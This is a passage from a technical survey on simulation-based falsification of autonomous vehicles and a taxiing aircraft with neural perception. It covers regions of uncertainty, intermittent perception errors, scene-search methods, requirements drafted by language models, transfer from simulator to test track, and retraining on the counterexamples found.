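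| Starting speed and distance | Picture of the vehicle ahead | Satisfaction margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | middle of the road, misread | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | middle of the road, misread | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | moved to the right, recognised | +9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | middle of the road, misread | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | moved to the left, recognised | +12.41 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | misread | +9.93 |
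| 24 mph, 35 m | misread | +7.40 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | misread | +7.67 |

In the first row, the car starts at 25 mph and a distance of 40 m, which is in the region of uncertainty. That distance sets the second of the three picture numbers to 0.2. The approximate classifier suggested that AlexNet would miss a car near the middle of the road in a dark picture, so Dreossi and colleagues generated the picture (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) and ran the full simulation. The margin was −24.60, which presumably means that the simulated car continued 24.6 m past the obstacle's position, since the requirement compares the distance with zero.

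At 28 mph and 50 m, the car stopped with 9.93 m to spare despite the error. The best evidence that the misread image causes the failure comes from the two runs at 27 mph and 45 m, which differ only in the sideways position of the vehicle ahead. The margin was −23.86 when AlexNet misread the image and +9.09 when the vehicle was moved to where AlexNet recognises it.

Inception-v3 made its isolated error on a picture of a vehicle 4.88 m away, well within radar range, so the error had no effect on braking. From that distance, the car collided at any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, as it would have with a perfect classifier. Correcting the error would therefore improve the network's accuracy without making the car safer.

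These counterexamples may be due as much to the controller as to the network. A car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) that starts braking 30 m from the obstacle needs to slow by only about 2.1 m/s² to stop in time, which is gentle braking, so radar should have prevented the collision in the first row. It's also odd that starting 5 m farther back, at 45 m, changed an overshoot of 24.60 m into a stop 7.67 m short of the obstacle. The way the controller switches between its modes might explain this, or the network may have recognised the vehicle later in the run, but Dreossi and colleagues don't discuss it.

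The experiment also doesn't show how much computation the region of uncertainty saves. Dreossi and colleagues didn't compare their method with a search that ignores the region, and in their other experiment, with a network that detects cows, they searched the complete system directly.

### Safe when always right and safe when always wrong

The method discards every start that is safe under both stand-ins. In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues described the region of uncertainty as containing all the conditions in which a malfunctioning network could make the system fail. But the stand-ins cover only two of the possible patterns of right and wrong answers. A ten-second run at ten pictures a second contains 100 pictures, so there are $2^{100}$ such patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

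Testing two error patterns is enough if an extra error can never increase the satisfaction margin. The always-wrong detector then produces the lowest margin, so any starting state that is safe with it is safe under every other pattern. The Simulink experiment roughly meets this condition. It always has a stationary vehicle ahead, so the detector's only possible error is to miss it. A miss would presumably delay braking or make no difference, and needless braking can't occur.

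A detector that reports an obstacle on a clear road can break the requirement. The following example is reasoning, not a published result. A self-driving car waits at a junction with a clear road ahead and another car 5 m behind. The requirement is that the gap to the car behind never falls below 2 m. While the detector reports a clear road, the car accelerates to 20 m/s and then holds that speed, and the other car follows 20 m behind. If the detector reports an obstacle, the car brakes at 8 m/s², or stays put if it hasn't moved yet. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then also brakes at 8 m/s².

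| Detector | What the car does | Smallest gap behind | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Sets off and cruises | 5 m | Holds |
| Always wrong | Never sets off | 5 m | Holds |
| Wrong for 1.7 s at cruising speed | Brakes from 20 to 6.4 m/s | None (collision) | Violated |

In the third case, the gap shrinks by 9 m before the rear driver reacts and by another 2.4 m before the false alarm ends. If the front car then holds 6.4 m/s, the rear car gains another 9 m while slowing to that speed. The total is 20.4 m, more than the initial gap of 20 m, so seventeen misclassified images in a row cause a crash. Neither stand-in reveals this crash, so the method would discard this starting condition without examining any images.

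There are two ways to close this gap. Developers could also require the car to reach a certain speed within a certain time. The always-wrong detector would then violate the requirement, which would put the start back into the region of uncertainty. This works only if somebody thinks of the missing requirement beforehand. Or developers could leave out the always-wrong detector and search everything in $U^{+}$, which Dreossi and colleagues mention as a simplification. This discards no start that is safe with perfect perception, but the search has more conditions to cover. It must also include errors that begin partway through a run, because a single misread image at the start would not reveal this crash.

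Simulations support part of this example. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) inserted temporary errors into the perception of a simulated car with automatic braking and cruise control. On the highway, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and the phantom lasted less than 0.3 s in nearly three-quarters of those cases. None of these runs ended in a collision, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the headway dropped below 1.2 s immediately after the false braking. The experiment shows that brief false alarms can cause hard braking, but not that they lead to rear-end crashes.

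When the perception system briefly lost the car ahead, for more than 0.4 s, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. No runs ended in a collision without inserted errors. The collisions happened after the system detected the car again, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked late.

A brief error can also produce an output that a constant one can't. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) searched for sequences of disturbances to laser scans that would mislead a car's tracking and prediction software. In one case, removing 15 laser points from a vehicle at a single moment almost reversed its detected heading, and the software predicted that it would drive the opposite way. When a different algorithm hid the vehicle in every scan, the software made no prediction at all. They tested perception alone, so the results don't show how a car would have reacted.

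A system's outputs also changed before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to Fortune (2019), the vehicle's radar first observed her about 5.6 s before the impact, and the system labelled her as a vehicle. It then changed the label several times and failed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. The changing labels were not the only problem, because the design also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But a test with one constant wrong label would not have reproduced what happened.

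### Errors that come and go

Later methods replace the two stand-ins with a perception component whose output can change at every step. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) let this component output anything. They applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and head within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

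The algorithm divides positions and headings into a few bands and models the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states. It then works backwards from the unsafe states, marking every estimate that could lead to one. The unmarked estimates give the weakest assumption, which describes every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe.

Position and heading each have three bands, so there are nine possible estimates, and three of them make the controller steer straight ahead. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points along it therefore stays safe under any mixture of those three, even though only one is correct. In the junction example, the same method would list a long false alarm at cruising speed among the forbidden sequences.

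The calculation took only 82 seconds for this simple system with 303 possible estimates. However, Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real network never produces a forbidden sequence, so they propose checking its outputs while the aircraft is moving. The method also doesn't account for how often a network produces each sequence.

A developer can instead write down the harmful patterns directly. *The missing link* (2021) defines patterns of misperception over a whole drive, so that a safety argument can focus on the hazardous errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A search for failures would then look for 14 misses in a row. This is much more practical than trying every pattern, but the developer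 has to know how the tracker and the brakes behave.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of object, to calculate the probability that the car meets its requirement. The calculation assumes that the classifier draws a new label from this table at every step.

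In their example, a car must stop for a pedestrian on the pavement. The classifier labels the pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. The controller also slows down for other objects, so confusing the two does no harm until the last step. At the highest speed, the car needs nine labels of either kind and then a correct one:

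$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^{9} \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09$$

(The paper prints 0.895, apparently with a misplaced decimal point.) An always-wrong detector can't represent this, because it matters which wrong label the classifier gives and when. *Pacti* (2023) works in reverse, calculating limits on the confusion matrix from a desired probability of success.

Like other models that treat errors as independent, this one is too optimistic about fog. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows errors to persist. It models missed detections as a random process that switches between modes, such as measurement available and measurement missing, and adds random noise to the measurements. For cars whose motion fits a linear model, it derives a condition under which the average squared deviation from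 the desired state remains bounded. This bound is weaker than a requirement such as "always at least 2 m", because individual runs can still end in a collision when the average is bounded.

None of this covers the size of an error, which matters when a network estimates a distance or an angle. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, compute a risk $\rho(s, \epsilon)$ for making an error $\epsilon$ in state $s$. It measures the future cost to safety if later errors follow an assumed distribution. They then give each state a weight:

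$$w(s) = \max_{\epsilon}\, \rho(s, \epsilon) - \rho(s, 0)$$

The weight is the risk of the worst error minus the risk of no error, so it works like a graded region of uncertainty. In an example from Corso and colleagues, a motor must keep a pendulum upright. The weight is highest where an accurate estimate can still prevent a fall. If the pendulum has already tipped too far to recover, the risk is high but the weight is low, because a correct estimate would not help.

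The direction of the error matters too. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 is less dangerous than an estimate of zero, because the motor still pushes the right way instead of doing nothing.

Because the risk includes later errors, it can account for errors that come and go, but it depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the real network. Corso and colleagues include a setting that shifts the calculation from average outcomes towards the worst ones. At its extreme, only the worst possible sequence of errors counts. Their method divides the states and errors into a grid, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of variables grows.

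## Searching scenes for violations of the requirement

The methods in the last section narrow down the dangerous conditions before simulating the complete car. A more direct approach is to simulate the whole car from the start, with its real network, and keep changing the scene until the car violates the requirement. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, argued for this over testing networks on still images. In a simulation, each camera image shows the view from the car's current position, so a run includes the combination of misses and false alarms that the network produces as the car drives. This is slow, because one realistic simulation can take a minute or more.

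### The search loop

The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose values for the scene parameters, such as the time of day and the position of a parked car.
2. Simulate the complete system in that scene.
3. Compute the satisfaction margin of the run.
4. Use the margins so far to choose the next values, and stop when the time runs out or enough runs have a negative margin.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont et al., 2019) describes an open-source toolkit built around this loop. The user supplies an executable model of the car, a description of its surroundings and a requirement. VerifAI sends each scene to the simulator over a network connection, receives the resulting trajectory and computes its margin. It treats the simulator as a black box, so it works with many simulators. It records the counterexamples in a table with a column for each scene parameter, which helps developers see what the failures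 have in common.

In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 m. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the approaching car. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange. The lane change then started too late, and the cars collided.

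### Describing scenes in Scenic

Giving each scene parameter its own separate range would allow many useless scenes, such as two cars in the same place. Scenic is a programming language that avoids this. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and it can place a car at random along a lane and rule out arrangements that break a stated constraint. Later versions can also describe how cars and pedestrians behave during the run.

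*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses Scenic to describe a scene in which a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses hesitantly. The program fixes the starting positions and varies three quantities. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 s after the car, walks 4 to 7 m and then hesitates for 1 to 3 s, with every value in each range equally likely.

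Developers can also base scenes on real accidents. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017, a year before the fatal crash there, a driver turning left hit a self-driving car that was going straight. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a Scenic program that keeps this arrangement and varies the cars' positions. They used it to study how early a warning from the junction would have to reach the self-driving car.

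The choice of distribution also determines what a failure rate measures. Fremont and colleagues sampled 1,294 scenes from their pedestrian program, and 2% violated the requirement. This rate applies to pedestrians who hesitate exactly as the program describes, which real pedestrians may rarely do.

### Choosing the next test

Search methods differ mainly in how much they need to know about the system.

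| Method | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random or evenly spaced sampling | A simulator | Failures are very rare |
| Bayesian optimisation | A margin that changes smoothly with a few parameters | The margin jumps, or there are many parameters |
| Cross-entropy method | Enough runs for several rounds | Failures depend on combinations of parameters or lie in several separate regions |
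| Gradients | A differentiable model of every step from the scene to the margin | The margin is flat, or the search gets stuck at a local minimum |
| Reachability-guided search | A model of the motion with a known error bound | The computed bounds are too loose to rule anything out |

If 2% of scenes fail, 150 random tests have about a 5% chance of missing every failure. If one scene in a million fails, getting that chance down to 5% takes about three million tests. Evenly spaced sampling, such as the lattice in the braking study, doesn't concentrate on dangerous scenes any more than random sampling does.

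For parameters without a natural order, such as colour, developers can use a covering array, a short list of tests that contains every pair of parameter values at least once. Tuncali and colleagues simulated a street with parked cars and a pedestrian who walks out between them and then turns back. With each continuous parameter reduced to four values, the simulation's 16 parameters allow about 31 billion combinations, but a covering array of 47 tests included all 2,562 pairs. The array could still miss a failure that requires three particular values at once.

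Tuncali and colleagues then searched further from the most promising of the 47 tests with simulated annealing, which changes the parameters at random and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. They compared three strategies in 20 trials of 200 simulations each, with a margin near zero as the target. Covering arrays with annealing came closest on average, followed by covering arrays with random search and then random search alone. They chose this target because collisions were easy to find with their simple controller, so the experiment doesn't show how much sooner a guided search finds a rare failure.

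Bayesian optimisation, which VerifAI also offers, fits a statistical model to the margins measured so far. The model estimates the margin of each untested scene and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method then tests a scene where the estimated margin is low or the uncertainty is high. This suits slow simulators because each run informs the choice of the next. However, the usual models assume that similar scenes have similar margins, which is false if a network stops detecting the cones when a car's colour is changed to orange.

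The cross-entropy method works in rounds. Suppose a developer varies the sideways position of the vehicle ahead over four intervals and the light over two. Each variable's intervals start out equally likely, and the first eight tests happen to cover each combination once.

| Position | Margin in the dark (m) | Margin in bright light (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 11 |
| Centre-left | 1 | 4 |
| Centre-right | 2 | 7 |
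| Right | 5 | 12 |

The method keeps tests 1, 2, 4 and 5, the half with the lowest margins. Two are centre-left, one is centre-right and one is on the right, so the new shares for position are 0%, 50%, 25% and 25%. Three of the four are dark, which gives 75% dark and 25% bright. These shares minimise the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a distribution fits the kept tests.

With a share of 0%, the method would never test the left again, so it averages the new shares with the old ones. The next round uses shares of 12.5% for left, 37.5% for centre-left and 25% for each of the other two positions, and 62.5% for dark. The search is now more likely to test the most dangerous combination, centre-left in the dark, even though no test has failed yet. The probability of that combination has risen from 12.5% to 0.375 × 0.625, or 23%.

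This version updates each parameter separately. If the network failed only on the left in the dark and on the right in bright light, the kept tests would be evenly split between left and right and between dark and bright, so the shares would barely change.

### Using more knowledge of the system

A gradient shows how to change every parameter at once to lower the margin fastest, but computing it requires a differentiable model. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of vehicle motion in which acceleration and turning rate determine the path. It expresses the dangerous manoeuvre itself, such as a car ahead braking sharply, as an STL formula, then adjusts that car's path in small steps until the formula holds.

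Because the exact margin reflects only the worst instant, Zeng and colleagues replace the minimum of the values $v_j$ with a smooth version:

$$-\zeta \log \sum_j e^{-v_j/\zeta}$$

A small $\zeta$ keeps the result close to the true minimum. For the braking run with margins of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1.5 m, setting $\zeta$ to 0.5 m gives a smooth minimum of 0.80 m, compared with the true minimum of 1 m. The worst instant now contributes about 67% of the gradient, and the instants at 1.5 and 2 m contribute about 24% and 9%. The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum, so it can be negative for a safe run. A falsifier that uses it must confirm each counterexample with the exact margin.

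Gradient-based search can also satisfy the formulas without producing a useful test. In tests with hand-written formulas on 400 cases, 71% of the generated scenarios were valid, meaning that the threat occurred as described and the tested car could still avoid a crash. The rate fell to 1% when gradients from the tested car's safety conditions could also change the attacking car's path, because the easiest way to keep the tested car safe was to move the attacker away. Zeng and colleagues therefore use each condition to adjust only one vehicle's path. Their model contains paths but no camera images, so it can't produce a gradient for a detector's mistakes.

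Reachability-guided search uses mathematical bounds to rule out whole groups of runs. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies it to control programs that choose between several formulas at each step. Its engine controller chooses between four formulas, so ten steps allow about a million ($4^{10}$) sequences of choices. The requirement is that for 30 s the vehicle's speed stays below 100 mph or the engine speed stays below 4,300 revolutions per minute (rpm).

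RampoNN first calculates the range of commands that each formula can produce. It passes these ranges through a neural network that models the physics and, allowing for the network's known error, gets lower and upper bounds on the margin of every run in a group. If the lower bound is above zero, it discards the group as safe. If the upper bound is below zero, every run in the group violates the requirement. Otherwise, it splits the group at the next choice. A conventional falsifier, S-TaLiRo, then searches only the sequences that remain uncertain.

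The bounds have to be tight. RampoNN tightens them by building its networks from Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients directly limit the values the polynomials can take. For one large engine model, the computed set of outputs had about 20 times the volume of the set found by sampling, compared with about 18,700 times for a standard network of the same shape. (The paper's text gives the first excess as 19%, but its table gives 1,900%.)

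Tsujio and colleagues tested RampoNN on the engine and a water tank, with up to ten steps and a limit of three hours per run. RampoNN found the most violations and shortened the search by up to 98.27%. S-TaLiRo alone ran out of time before finding any violations that needed a long sequence of choices, and the version with standard networks found no violations at all.

RampoNN also helped repair an engine controller. It found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds. The developer added a safety mode, and RampoNN found a new violation in the switch to that mode in 64 seconds. After another correction, RampoNN searched for 17 minutes and found no violations. That result isn't a full proof, because S-TaLiRo had to search the remaining uncertain sequences and can miss failures. Neither test system had a camera, and a driving scene would also need bounds on the detector's output.

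### Where the margin misleads

A search can't use the margin to find failures where the margin doesn't change. In the braking study, shifting the vehicle ahead sideways was enough to turn a collision into a safe stop. If the margin stays the same right up to the point where the network stops detecting the vehicle, the safe runs provide no evidence that a failure is nearby.

A developer can sometimes remove a flat region by rewriting the requirement. Tuncali and colleagues required the car to keep clear of objects in the corridor ahead, but this requirement gives no useful margin for a pedestrian still at the side of the road. They added the condition that the distance to each object must not be negative. This condition can never fail, but its margin equals the distance, so the search can use it to detect when the pedestrian is getting closer.

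Learned controllers may make the margin less useful too. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) ran S-TaLiRo on three industrial systems, each with a conventional and a learned controller. S-TaLiRo found violations in an average of 26.25 out of 30 runs with the conventional controllers and 18.25 with the learned ones. For a steam condenser, the average search took 0.2 s with the conventional controller and 73.9 s with the learned ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul attribute these differences to the complexity of learned controllers. But the learned controllers may have violated the requirements less often, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

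Requirements that combine different units can send the search the wrong way. Take the engine requirement, where the margin of "or" is the larger of the two margins:

| Run | Margin without rescaling | Margin as a share of each limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mph, 4,280 rpm | 40 (from speed) | 0.40 (from speed) |
| 101 mph, 4,200 rpm | 100 (from engine speed) | 0.02 (from engine speed) |

The second run has already passed the speed limit and needs only 100 rpm more to violate the requirement. Without rescaling, the search would still rank the first run ahead of it. Zeng and colleagues divide each quantity by a typical value. This keeps the sign of the margin, but the developer has to decide what is typical.

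Merging several requirements can also hide a search's progress towards violating each one. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) simulated a junction where a car had to stay at least 5 m from each of five others. The cross-entropy method found no failures when a failure meant violating all five requirements. A method that kept the five margins separate and ranked them by priority violated four requirements, or all five when it ran simulations in parallel. That method also chose its tests differently, so separate margins may not explain the whole improvement.

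A successful search may return the same failure over and over. Once the cross-entropy method has found one dangerous region, it puts more and more tests there. Viswanadha and colleagues counter this with a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. For each interval $j$ of a parameter, the rule computes

$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}}$$

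where $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the share of tests in the interval that failed, $T_j$ is the number of tests there and $t$ is the total number of tests. The next test uses the interval with the highest $Q_j$. After 100 tests, an interval with 30 failures in 60 tests scores 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89. An interval with no failures in five tests scores 1.36, so it comes next. In seven driving scenarios, this rule found slightly fewer counterexamples than the cross-entropy method, but they were more varied.

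Tuncali and colleagues looked for scenes with margins near zero, where a small improvement in the car might prevent the collision. The scene with the lowest margin can be less useful, because it may involve a pedestrian who steps out so late that no car could stop.

### Requirements drafted by language models

Someone still has to write the formulas. Zeng and colleagues had six language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, draft them from descriptions of common types of crash. A program then checked each draft for errors, such as unknown quantities, physically impossible accelerations or a car that reacts to an attack before it can observe the attack. The language model could correct its draft up to three times.

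The check rejected 111 of 698 first drafts (16%), and 61 of those could not run. The rejected drafts led to 3 valid scenarios without correction and 15 with it.

A formula that passes the check can still be wrong. Only 152 of the 698 attempts (22%) produced a valid scenario of the requested type, as judged by separate programs that Zeng and colleagues had written beforehand. In 408 of the 543 failed attempts that reached the path search, the search couldn't satisfy a condition about staying on the road. Typically, the drafted formula required a turning or crossing car to stay within the other car's road. Some drafted formulas were also too strict, and rejected three of six published examples that the separate programs accepted.

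These errors are fairly easy to notice because the search returns nothing or rejects its own result. A formula that is satisfiable but describes the wrong event would be more dangerous because the test would run normally. The separate judges guard against this, but people had to write one for each type of crash.

When the language models wrote scoring code instead of formulas, 100 of 698 attempts succeeded. However, in the comparison that Zeng and colleagues had planned in advance, formulas had an advantage of only 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −8 to +14. The formulas produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash types that the data could represent, but only one each for four of those 11.

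### From the simulator to a test track

A counterexample is useful only if the real car can fail in the same way. Fremont and colleagues tested whether simulated failures carry over to a real car, using the hesitant pedestrian scenario at GoMentum Station, a test site in California that they had recreated in the simulator. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running the Apollo driving software, and a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. The requirement was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 m apart.

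They chose two simulated scenes that violated the requirement, three that satisfied it but lay close to failures, and two that were clearly safe. They drove these seven scenes 23 times in all.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Runs that violated the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 8 | 5 (62.5%), including one collision |
| Safe, but close to failures | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

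If the runs were independent, a difference this large between the failing scenes and the rest would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulator did help pick dangerous tests. But the 62.5% comes from eight runs of only two scenes. Even if those runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

Individual distances in simulation matched those on the track poorly. One scene had a minimum distance of 4.78 m in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 m on the track. The run that unexpectedly violated the requirement had a minimum distance of 1.94 m, against 5.85 m in simulation. Part of the difference came from the equipment, which required someone to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But when Fremont and colleagues fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator, the car's simulated path still differed substantially from the real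 one. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough for a guarantee obtained in simulation to hold for the real car.

Replaying the recordings revealed the likely cause of each of the six violations. The collision happened after Apollo's perception system lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner switched back and forth between giving way and driving on, so a better perception network would probably not have prevented those violations.

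## Retraining on the failures found

A simulator knows where it has put every car and road marking, so it can supply the correct label for any image that a network misread. Developers can use such images as training data. The full cycle has five steps:

1. Search for runs that violate the requirement and record their scene parameters.
2. Diagnose the failures by finding out what they have in common and whether the network caused them.
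3. Generate labelled images of similar scenes.
4. Retrain the network on them.
5. Search again with the new network.

Adversarial training only changes the pixels of an existing image slightly, so a picture taken at noon still shows noon. The retraining cycle changes the scene itself and can turn noon into dusk. It also selects scenes by whether the vehicle violates its requirement, rather than by the network's loss. It is slower than adversarial training because each new cycle needs many slow simulations.

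### Adding misread pictures

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues tried retraining without a vehicle. They trained squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in images, on 1,500 synthetic road pictures. On ordinary test pictures it scored 98% for both precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of cars it finds). They then collected pictures on which either score fell below 75%, added 750 of them to the training set and kept others for testing.

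| Added to the training set | Gain in precision on misread pictures | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of existing pictures | 4.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Misread pictures found by random sampling | 14.4 points | 14.6 points |
| Misread pictures found by evenly spread sampling | 16.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Misread pictures found by the cross-entropy method | 16.1 points | 6.2 points |

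The misread pictures helped about three times as much as the altered copies. But they were also new pictures, with cars in new places, and that alone might have helped. Dreossi and colleagues didn't test retraining on 750 ordinary new pictures.

Analysing the misread pictures helped the researchers find others more efficiently. White Porsches, yellow Corvettes and light green Fiats appeared most often in a table of these pictures, as did a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When the researchers concentrated on these features, they found 329 misread pictures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 by random sampling. Retraining on 250 pictures chosen this way worked almost as well as retraining on 750 found at random. Dreossi and colleagues later built the method into VerifAI.

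However, this experiment selected pictures by the detector's errors alone, whether or not those errors would have made a car crash.

### The cow on the road

In their 2018 paper on semantic adversarial learning, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia put retrained networks back into a simulated car. The car followed a fixed route and braked whenever a small network labelled the camera image "cow". The network had learned from 1,000 road pictures with and without cows and was 95% accurate. A search then found obstacle positions, orientations and colours that led to a collision.

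The researchers added misread images to the training set and trained two new networks with different loss functions. Both reached about 92% accuracy on held-out images. The car still hit the obstacle with either network, but at a lower speed because the new networks detected the obstacle earlier. The paper gives no speeds, but braking earlier can greatly reduce the speed of impact. For example, a car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s hits an obstacle at 12.6 m/s if it starts braking 15 m away, and at 8.9 m/s if it starts 20 m away. Both collisions violate the requirement, although the second has half the impact energy.

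There may have been too few new images. According to the paper, they were the images in the original test set that the network had misread. If that set was the 200 images held back from training, an error rate of 5% would give about ten new images.

A related experiment tested whether a network can learn to avoid confident mistakes in particular. It used a hinge loss:

$$\max\left(0,\; k + \max_{i \ne l} \hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_l\right)$$

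Here $\hat{y}_l$ is the network's confidence in the correct label, and the inner maximum is its highest confidence in a wrong one. With $k = -0.1$, a wrong answer incurs no penalty unless the network's confidence in it exceeds its confidence in the correct label by more than 0.1. The table gives the accuracy and the log loss, which penalises confident errors, on ordinary test images and on images that the original network misclassified.

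| $k$ | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, misread images | Log loss, ordinary images | Log loss, misread images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 11% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| −0.01 | 77% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| −0.05 | 52% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| −0.25 | 51% | 77% | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Dreossi and colleagues concluded that a negative $k$ improves accuracy on the misread images but lowers it on ordinary ones, and called the result very preliminary. The loss is very large. With two labels, an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing if half the images show cows.

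The log loss suggests that these networks had learned very little. A network that gives both labels a confidence of 50% on every image has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and every log loss in the table is within about 0.01 of that. Such a network also has a hinge loss of zero for any $k$ of zero or less, because the expression after the comma reduces to $k$ when the two confidences are equal. A network can therefore minimise the hinge loss without distinguishing cows from empty roads. If most of the misread images were missed cows, a network that leaned slightly towards "cow" would score well on them and about 50% on the rest. The 89% is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned to recognise the difficult cases.

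### The taxiing aircraft

The most complete trial of the cycle involved TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the system with VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane.

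Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times. To get more varied tests, the researchers let it start up to 8 m to either side, which called for a weaker requirement:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}\,\big(|c(t)| \le 1.5\big)$$

$\mathbf{F}$, for "finally", means "eventually". The aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds or less and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

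Boeing didn't initially tell the researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to find the gaps in the training data themselves. They varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

Plots of the satisfaction margin against each parameter revealed two causes of failure. Between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, the aircraft veered off completely. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings. TaxiNet also failed consistently in the dim light of early morning.

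The aircraft's own shadow was another cause, and it was harder to find. TaxiNet did very well at noon, but its results fluctuated on cloudless afternoons, even though the runway was bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and then moved across it. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

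They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's errors caused the failures. A controller that tolerated larger errors might have met the requirement in some of these runs, but this test doesn't cover that possibility.

For the first round of retraining, they kept the number of images and the training settings the same and changed only the scenes.

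| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with extra scenes from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came without targeting the failures. Training on random scenes, drawn without any selection from the same Scenic program as the tests, raised success by 27 points. The original training set had evidently covered the tested conditions poorly. Broader coverage also removed the effects of clouds and time of day, but the networks trained on random or evenly spread scenes still performed badly at the intersection.

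The last set in the table targeted that problem. With it, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed by several metres. On the rest of the runway, the aircraft did worse than with either of the other new sets.

Fremont and colleagues then took the network with the 82% success rate, added 20% more images to its training set in three ways, and continued training.

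| Images added | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| More random scenes | 85% |
| Scenes from the failure-rich distribution found by the cross-entropy method | 82% |
| Scenes at the intersection | 73% |

Retraining on images of the worst known failure lowered the success rate by nine points, while retraining on the same number of ordinary images raised it by three. The 2018 study of misread pictures did not make this comparison. If each rate comes from about 4,000 runs, random variation in the test runs accounts for only about one point in either direction. Random variation in training could account for more, since the paper reports only one network for each training set.

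Fremont and colleagues completed one cycle, and they considered the remaining failure rate of 14% clearly too high for a safety-critical system.

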